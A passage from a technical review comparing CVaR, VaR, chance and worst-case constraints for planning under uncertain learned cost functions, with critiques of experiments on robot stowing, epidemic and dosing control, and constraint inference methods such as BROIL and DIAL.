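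They then prove that this is unavoidable for a large class of measures that are weighted averages of quantiles. A robust estimate must give no weight to the most extreme quantiles, while subadditivity requires that the weights never decrease as outcomes get worse, so no measure in the class can be both robust and subadditive. Their remedy is to average the VaR over a range of levels that stops short of 1. For route A, averaging from 0.90 to 0.99 gives 6.0, so the route still fails. But this measure, like the chance constraint, ignores sufficiently unlikely hypotheses however bad they are, in this case any with a probability below 1%.

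VaR's robustness also requires a unique quantile, which a lumpy posterior can lack, and an estimate taken directly from the sample. Fitting a normal distribution first makes VaR's sensitivity grow with the square of the outlier, faster than the sensitivity of CVaR taken directly from the sample. The shortcut for normal posteriors therefore loses the advantage that Cont and colleagues claim for VaR.

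Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, reply that the classical notion of robustness is unsuitable for risk measures, and propose an index of how a risk measure trades robustness against sensitivity to the tail. Cont and colleagues concede that a strict version of the classical notion excludes even the sample mean. The reply is persuasive for a safety constraint, because the measure should respond clearly to a newly discovered catastrophe, but it is less so if the catastrophe is an artifact of the prior.

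Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018) give a different reply in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*. They point out that earlier comparisons applied VaR and CVaR to the same position, although an investor who has to limit VaR will choose a different position from one who has to limit CVaR. They optimize a position for each measure under one model, then evaluate it under a slightly different one. In many simple problems, the positions optimized for VaR lose their good properties after a tiny change in the model, while those optimized for CVaR generally keep them.

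The robot's case shows why. A planner with a chance constraint gains reward by using up its allowance for violations. Suppose H3 has a probability of exactly 0.10 in the model, so route A passes at β = 0.90 with a VaR of −1. If the correct probability is 0.101, the VaR is 20. By contrast, the best mixture under the CVaR constraint used B one time in six and C otherwise, and moving 0.001 of probability from H1 to H3 raises its CVaR from 0 to 0.008. A planner always optimizes, so this result is more relevant to it than the sensitivity of a fixed policy.

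### CVaR cannot be scored on its own

Another objection is that forecasts of CVaR are harder to check than forecasts of a mean or a quantile, because no scoring function gives the correct CVaR forecast the best expected score. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, calls a quantity elicitable if such a function exists. Squared error works for the mean, and a piecewise linear score works for a quantile.

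A short example proves that no suitable score exists. At β = 0.90, a certain loss of 1 has a CVaR of 1, and so does a loss that is 10 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. If a suitable score existed, the forecast 1 would have the best expected score for both distributions. It would also be best for an even mixture of the two, because the expected score of a mixture is the average of the expected scores. But the mixture's CVaR is (0.005 × 10 + 0.095 × 1)/0.10 = 1.45.

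*Coherence and elicitability* (2013) warns that an unsuitable score can rank skillful forecasts below the naive forecast that nothing will change. The standard solution comes from Fissler and Ziegel (2015), who show in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* that VaR and CVaR are elicitable as a pair under mild conditions, so forecasters who report both can be compared fairly. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) examines whether scores can judge the tail at all, even when forecasters report the entire distribution.

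The objection matters less for a posterior over cost functions than it does in finance. A bank can score each day's forecast against that day's loss, but a robot in one building is subject to one true rule, which it may never learn, so neither its VaR nor its CVaR can be scored. An operator with robots in 200 buildings could score VaR and CVaR together if the true rules and the sizes of the violations later became known. Even then, at β = 0.90 only about 20 of the buildings would be in the tail.

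### CVaR over several plausible posteriors

A designer who distrusts the posterior can require a policy to satisfy the CVaR constraint under every posterior in a set. The largest of several CVaRs is also a coherent risk measure, so the acceptable policies still form a convex set. With K posteriors over the same N hypotheses, the linear program needs K thresholds and KN slacks.

No extra variables are needed for the set of posteriors in which no hypothesis is more than κ times as probable as in the original. By the dual form, the largest CVaR at level β over this set equals the CVaR under the original posterior at level 1 − (1 − β)/κ. For κ = 2 and β = 0.90, that level is 0.95, at which Route C has a CVaR of 0.3 and fails. Route C's CVaR at level 0.90 is also 0.3 when H3's probability doubles to 0.08 and H1's falls by the same amount. A designer can therefore raise β to guard against probabilities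 that are wrong by a known factor.

A set of posteriors that all use the same cost functions does not cover errors of scale. The designer can instead include the same hypothesis at several scales. Suppose H3 counts at full scale with probability 0.02 and at 1/20 scale with probability 0.02. Route A then has a CVaR at 0.90 of (0.02 × 20 + 0.02 × 1 − 0.06 × 1)/0.10 = 3.6, so it fails. The largest scale contributes almost all of the positive cost in that sum, so the designer still has to decide how large a violation could plausibly be.

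## The policies each criterion produces in experiments

In the four-route example, the posterior mean and the chance constraint both sent the robot through the shortcut, CVaR sent it the long way around, and the worst-case constraint kept it at the door. The experiments with BROIL, robot stowing, epidemic and dosing control, and learned constraints each cover part of this comparison, but none plans with all four criteria on one posterior inferred from demonstrations. The uncertain quantity also differs between experiments, ranging from a reward function to the position of a shelf.

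### An aging machine

Brown and colleagues tested BROIL, their linear program over sampled reward functions, on two problems small enough that a reader can inspect the policies. In the first, a factory's machines age through four states, and in each state the factory can replace parts or do nothing. The cost of replacing parts is normally distributed. Doing nothing has a low expected cost, but that cost follows a gamma distribution whose tail grows as the machines age. They drew 2,000 reward functions from these distributions and optimized at β = 0.99, which leaves 20 samples in the tail.

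The policy with the best average return never replaces parts. The policy with the best CVaR always replaces them in the fourth state and does so at random in the second and third. As the weight on CVaR grows, the blended policies move from the average-return policy toward the CVaR policy. Brown and colleagues describe a small loss in average return for a large gain in CVaR.

Randomizing maintenance decisions can reduce the tail cost. Suppose replacing parts costs 5, or 20 with probability 0.01, and doing nothing costs 1, or 40 with probability 0.01, independently. At β = 0.99, always replacing has a CVaR of 20 and never replacing has a CVaR of 40. Doing nothing 28% of the time and replacing otherwise has a CVaR of about 15, because the two actions are rarely expensive under the same hypothesis. A factory with many machines pays the average over its random choices, so the earlier worry about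 averaging over a coin toss does not apply here.

The example clearly shows what the mean leaves out, but it is less informative about constraints because the samples come from a prior, it uses no demonstrations, and the costs have no budget. It also includes no chance-constrained or worst-case policy. A worst-case policy would have been awkward to define because a gamma distribution has no largest value, so the policy would depend on the most extreme of the 2,000 draws.

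### A shortcut that the demonstration does not cover

The second problem is a grid of white and red cells with unknown costs and an exit in the bottom right corner. The single demonstration reaches the exit over white cells only, and does not show what to do from the top right, where the shortest way out crosses red cells. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior and planned at β = 0.95, which leaves 100 samples in the tail.

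The policy for the posterior mean takes the shortcut through red. The CVaR policies depend on what BROIL measures:

- With the absolute objective, which uses each policy's own return, the CVaR policy still takes a shortcut, through the red cell on the far right.
- With the demonstrator-relative objective, which subtracts the demonstrator's return under the same reward function, the CVaR policy avoids red completely. It accepts the shortcut only as the weight on the mean rises.

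Brown and colleagues explain that the absolute objective has to guard against hypotheses in which white cells also have a high cost. For example, with two equally likely hypotheses, only the worse one is in the tail at β = 0.95. The shortcut crosses two white cells and one red cell, while the detour and the demonstrator's path each cross six white cells.

| | White costs 10, red costs 11 | White costs 1, red costs 10 | CVaR |
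|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 31 | 12 | 31 |
| Detour | 60 | 6 | 60 |
| Shortcut minus demonstrator | −29 | 6 | 6 |
| Detour minus demonstrator | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the same posterior and β, the absolute objective ranks the shortcut first and the relative objective ranks the detour first. The relative objective subtracts the demonstrator's cost under each hypothesis, which acts as a separate constraint budget for that hypothesis. If a designer instead gives every hypothesis the same budget, subtracting it shifts all the costs equally, and CVaR ranks the routes as the absolute objective does. The choice of budgets can therefore determine whether a cautious robot enters cells whose cost is uncertain.

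The absolute CVaR policy also depends on how rational the demonstrator is assumed to be. In one state that the demonstration covers, the policy takes a different action from the demonstrator. Brown and colleagues attribute this to their fairly low rationality parameter, which allows for occasional mistakes by the demonstrator. With a high value, the policy copies all the demonstrated actions.

The experiments also compare BROIL with two older methods. LPAL plans against the worst possible weighting of the features, so it always avoids red. It also tries to match how often the demonstrator visited each feature, which produces a highly random policy that does not always exit quickly. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which ignores risk, sometimes takes the shortcut and sometimes walks away from the exit. BROIL with the relative objective beats both methods on average return and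 CVaR.

That last result is weaker than it sounds. Brown and colleagues scored the policies across the posterior rather than against a true reward function. BROIL's linear program directly optimizes the trade-off between those two scores, so no other policy could have done better on the samples it used. LPAL is also a poor stand-in for a worst-case constraint, because its worst case covers every weighting of the features, including ones that the posterior makes very improbable. A fairer test would have a planner apply all four criteria to the same 2,000 samples.

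### Stowing a box in a slot of uncertain position

*Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) uses CVaR in a constraint. In its simulation, a robot arm inserts a box 62.5 mm wide into a slot 80 mm wide, which leaves 8.75 mm on each side. A camera estimates the slot's position with a standard deviation of 12 mm. If the arm aimed at the first estimate, the box would hit a side about 47% of the time.

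Uncertainty about the slot's position enters the safety rule in the same way as uncertainty about the cost function. For each possible position, the controller computes a safety margin, the smallest of three quantities over the planned motion: the clearance beyond a 2 mm buffer, the slack below an 80-newton limit on contact force, and the slack below an 80-newton limit on grip load. The violation is the negative of this margin, and its CVaR must be at most 0.

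The controller represents its belief with particles, which are sampled slot positions whose weights it updates as camera data comes in. Every 50 ms of simulated time, it draws 16 particles and 64 candidate motions, each a random variation on the current plan covering the next 0.6 seconds. It simulates every motion under every particle, for 1,024 simulations. Each motion's score is the sum of its average cost, half the CVaR of its cost, and, if the CVaR of its violation is positive, 250 times that CVaR. The controller then averages the variations, giving exponentially more weight to those with lower scores, carries out the first step of the resulting plan, and repeats the process.

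Enwerem and colleagues ran 11 trials for each setting, with these results:

| | β = 0.50 | β = 0.90 | β = 0.95 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful placements | 55% | 73% | 82% | 50% |
| Trials with outside contact | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Largest contact force (newtons) | 1,118 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Smallest margin (mm) | −28.4 | −23.4 | −23.4 | −28.2 |
| Particles in the tail | 8 | 2 | 1 | none |

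More cautious policies succeeded more often, whereas in the four-route example caution lowered the reward. In Enwerem and colleagues' illustrated example, the arm at β = 0.50 hits the shelf and retracts without placing the box. When a collision also makes the task fail, avoiding it improves both safety and task success.

There are too few trials to estimate the size of the effect. The gap between 55% and 82% is three successes, and by Fisher's exact test a gap at least that large would appear about 36% of the time between two equally good controllers. Zero contacts in 11 trials is consistent with a true contact rate of up to 24%, at 95% confidence. The baseline's 50% is not possible with 11 trials, since five successes are 45% and six are 55%.

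It is also unclear which change produced the improvement, because Enwerem and colleagues raised the CVaR levels in the objective and the constraint together. The last step, from 0.90 to 0.95, compares two poorly estimated tails. The controller rounds the number of tail particles up, so at 0.95 it plans for the single worst of 16 particles, which makes the constraint a worst-case one.

The baseline labelled "chance-constrained" uses no probabilities. It plans as if the slot were exactly at the posterior mean and requires the margin there to be at least −0.05, so it can miss the risk entirely. For example, if the slot is equally likely to be 12 mm to the left or 12 mm to the right, the box fits at the mean position with 8.75 mm to spare on each side, but it overlaps a wall by 3.25 mm in both possible positions. Even the posterior-mean constraint would reject this plan, because it averages the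 two violations. Computing the cost at the mean position gives the same result as averaging the costs of the possible positions only when the cost is linear in the unknown quantity.

The tolerance weakens the baseline further. If the controller measures distance in meters, a tolerance of −0.05 allows an overlap of 50 mm, almost six times the clearance. So the experiment compares planning with a belief to planning with a point estimate. Enwerem and colleagues say that it does not isolate either CVaR term, and it is not evidence that CVaR does better than a chance constraint over the same particles.

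The mixed margin has a related problem because it takes the minimum of a distance and two forces without rescaling them. With distances in meters and forces in newtons, exceeding a force limit by one newton counts as much as a one-meter overlap.

A CVaR of at most 0 implies the chance constraint for each planned motion separately. The CVaR covers both the unknown slot position and the random noise in the motion, so it is the pooled version described earlier. For a whole task, Enwerem and colleagues add up the failure probabilities of successive plans, which gives a lower bound of 1 − T(1 − β) on the probability that none of T plans fails. At β = 0.95, this bound reaches zero after 20 plans, or one second of motion. The guarantee also applies only to the exact problem, and they note that it does not carry over to the sampled controller, which only penalizes violations. In one trial at β =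 0.50, the estimated CVaR stayed at or below 0 while the simulated contact force became very large.

Two other measurements do not fit the main results well. The smallest margin was negative in every setting, even those that recorded no contact force, so the clearance model and the physics simulation define contact differently. The average final distance from the target was largest, 131.8 mm, at β = 0.95, the level with the most successes, although a success requires a final distance of at most 60 mm. If that average covers all 11 trials, the two failures at this level ended at least 45 cm from the target on average, perhaps because the controller stopped well short of the slot.

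Each decision took about 1.2 seconds of computing, 24 times too long for real time. Almost all of that time went into simulating the motions, and the CVaR calculation added a negligible amount.

### Epidemic control and drug dosing

Go and colleagues come closest to directly comparing the two main criteria, because they apply a chance constraint and a CVaR constraint to the same posterior samples. Their posteriors are over physical parameters, and their goal is to decide when to take a single measurement before acting.

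In the epidemic problem, the unknowns are the rates at which people with and without symptoms infect others and recover. The decision is how strictly to quarantine each group, and the cost rises steeply as quarantine approaches 100%. The constraint requires the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that describes the growth of infections to be at most −0.05, so that the outbreak shrinks. In the dosing problem, the unknowns are how fast the body absorbs and eliminates a drug and the volume it spreads through. The decision is the dose, which must keep the peak concentration below a toxic threshold, as judged by one of the two criteria, and bring the average total exposure up to a minimum.

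For each possible measurement time, Go and colleagues simulated 500 datasets, drew 40 posterior samples for each, and solved the decision problem. Under the chance constraint, the expected cost was fairly flat for measurements between days 7 and 10 of the epidemic, and good measurement times for the dosing problem ran from about hour 15 to hour 23. The CVaR constraint gave the same pattern. A gradient-based search chose hour 22 for the drug under both criteria. The most informative measurement times were day 5 for the epidemic and hour 17 for the drug.

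Part of this agreement follows from how the problems are set up. In the dosing problem, peak concentration and total exposure are both proportional to the dose, and the planner wants the smallest dose. The best dose is therefore the smallest one that reaches the required exposure. The toxicity constraint only limits the dose from above, so it either allows this dose or leaves the problem with no solution. As a result, the two criteria give the same dose whenever the problem has a solution under both.

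The two criteria could still differ in how often they find no acceptable decision. When the chance constraint made a case infeasible, Go and colleagues used the average cost of the feasible cases in its place. This is reasonable for showing a trend over measurement times, but it hides the main way the criteria could disagree about a dose.

In the epidemic problem, the constraint does determine the cost, but the chance constraint is an approximation. Go and colleagues rank the samples by weight, keep the heaviest ones until they cover 90% of the probability, and require the decision to satisfy the constraint under all of them. With roughly equal weights, they keep 36 of 40 samples and drop the four lightest, whether or not those are the hardest to satisfy. If weight is unrelated to difficulty, the hardest sample is kept about nine times out of ten, and the planner then faces something close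 to a worst-case constraint. The CVaR constraint at the same level only requires the average over the worst four samples to be at most 0. The approximate chance constraint can therefore be stricter than CVaR at the same β, which an exact chance constraint never is.

Their timings are useful, since few papers report both criteria side by side. Each figure is for one evaluation of the objective at a single measurement time, including its gradient:

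| Problem | Chance constraint (approximate) | CVaR constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 387 seconds | 395 seconds |
| Drug dose | 5.4 seconds | 16.1 seconds |

In the epidemic problem, the criterion hardly affects computation time. In the dosing problem, CVaR takes three times as long, probably because it adds a threshold and 40 slack variables to a problem whose only decision variable is the dose. The chance constraint is fast because the retained samples are chosen in advance.

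Go and colleagues also define a version that plans at the posterior mean of the parameters, but they report results only for the other two. They do not show how quarantine rates differed between those two.

### CVaR of a learned feasibility score

*DIAL* (Yoo and Seo, 2025) learns the constraint from demonstrations of several tasks and applies it to a new one. Like the variational method described earlier, it outputs a Beta distribution over a feasibility score, but for each trajectory instead of each state–action pair. Low scores are bad, so the trajectory's cost is 1 minus the CVaR of the lower tail. The policy must keep its average trajectory cost within a budget.

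For the two Beta distributions from the first section, which have the same mean but very different amounts of evidence behind them, the costs at β = 0.90 are:

| Cost based on | Beta(19, 1) | Beta(1,900, 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Quantile | 0.114 | 0.056 |
| CVaR | 0.158 | 0.059 |

The quantile row corresponds to the confidence-aware method of Subramanian and colleagues, which is closer to a chance constraint. For a single score like this one, the quantile and the CVaR behave similarly because the score's range of 0 to 1 limits how large a violation can appear.

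Adding the CVaRs of individual cells gives the CVaR of the total cost only if all the cells are bad together. Otherwise the sum is too high, so this method errs toward caution. For example, the CVaRs of ten cells with Beta(19, 1) scores add up to 1.58, but if the scores are independent, the CVaR of the total cost is only about 0.8.

Yoo and Seo avoid this by scoring whole trajectories, but they still take the CVaR for each run and then average over runs. Since CVaR is convex, this average is at least as large as the CVaR of the average cost. For the earlier policy that picks a side with a fair coin flip, the average CVaR is 1, while the CVaR of the average cost is 0.5.

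The experiments covered a simulated intersection and four robot control tasks. The comparison methods were MERL, which infers a reward function for each demonstrated task, and MECL, which infers a single best constraint for each task and averages these constraints. The table gives average reward and average cost on the new robot task, with the cost limit in brackets. Each figure is an average over 20 episodes for each of five random seeds.

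| Task (cost limit) | MERL: reward, cost | MECL: reward, cost | DIAL: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar (0.5) | 74.2, 4.26 | 36.2, 0.64 | 92.9, 0.41 |
| CartPole (5) | 695, 99.4 | 694, 86.1 | 693, 3.66 |
| BasicNav (10) | 215, 98.7 | 210, 74.7 | 213, 4.32 |
| PointGoal (25) | 13.3, 34.3 | 7.08, 27.5 | 10.55, 20.3 |

DIAL is the only method within the limit on every task, and it gives up little reward except on PointGoal. But it also differs from the other two methods in ways unrelated to CVaR, because it learns one constraint shared across tasks and starts the new task from a policy already trained to explore safely. Yoo and Seo do not report results for DIAL with the mean in place of CVaR, so the table does not show how much using CVaR contributes.

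Yoo and Seo used a modest risk level. Converted to β, it was 0.50 on the intersection and three of the robot tasks, and 0.90 only on PointGoal. They chose the level by grid search, and their maps of where the policy goes show why one might tune it. A cautious level suits demonstrations that run close to the real boundary, and a bolder one suits demonstrations that stay far from it. Tuned this way, β corrects for the demonstrators' habits and no longer expresses how much risk a designer is willing to accept. Finding a good value also requires some way to check the policy against the true constraint.

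In the intersection task, the features are known in advance: speeding, following too closely, colliding and leaving the road. The Beta distributions cover only how often each is allowed to happen, so only the budgets are uncertain. This avoids most of the difficulty with scale, because the costs measure the same events under every hypothesis. DIAL had the highest reward and the fewest violations when given many demonstrations. With only a few, the method of Lindner and colleagues, which builds a set of safe behavior from the demonstrations, did slightly better on the new task.

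### CVaR across runs under a learned constraint

*Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Liu, 2024) applies CVaR to the total cost of a run under the current learned cost function, so its CVaR covers only the randomness of the environment. To reduce epistemic uncertainty, which here is uncertainty about the constraint itself, the method also trains on generated trajectories that resemble the demonstrations. This keeps it from marking cells as forbidden just because the few demonstrations missed them, but it does not plan against the uncertainty that remains.

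On three small grids where a random action replaced the robot's own 1% of the time, the rate of constraint violations fell sharply:

| Method | Grid 1 | Grid 2 | Grid 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best constraint | 53% | 33% | 63% |
| Variational posterior over constraints | 35% | 33% | 45% |
| Xu and Liu | 13% | 9% | 34% |

Their method also earned more reward than the other two on all three grids. The variational method is the one by Liu, Luo and colleagues described earlier, which learns a posterior but plans with its mean. The CVaR in the last row is taken over runs, and the constraint behind it comes from different training, so the last two rows are not a comparison of the mean and CVaR on a constraint posterior.

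Xu and Liu also tested the risk measure alone. They gave the agents the true constraint and trained the same algorithm twice on a simulated running robot with noisy movements, once limiting the expected cost and once limiting the CVaR at level 0.75. In most cases, the CVaR version violated the constraint less often, though it was sometimes so conservative that it earned little reward. On a grid, their algorithm moved diagonally away from the forbidden cells, leaving room for a slip, while a standard method moved alongside them.

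A smaller budget could produce much of the same effect. Costs are never negative, so if at least 75% of runs have no cost at all, the worst 25% contain all of the cost, and

CVaR_0.75 = E[cost] / 0.25 = 4 · E[cost]

Limiting this CVaR to a budget d is the same as limiting the expected cost to d/4, unless more than a quarter of runs have some cost. A fair comparison would therefore also tune the budget of the risk-neutral planner.

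Taking CVaR across runs cannot correct a wrong constraint. On the third grid, Xu and Liu's method violated the true constraint in 34% of runs when 1% of actions were random, and in 38% when 0.1% were. If random actions had caused most of these violations, the rate should have dropped.
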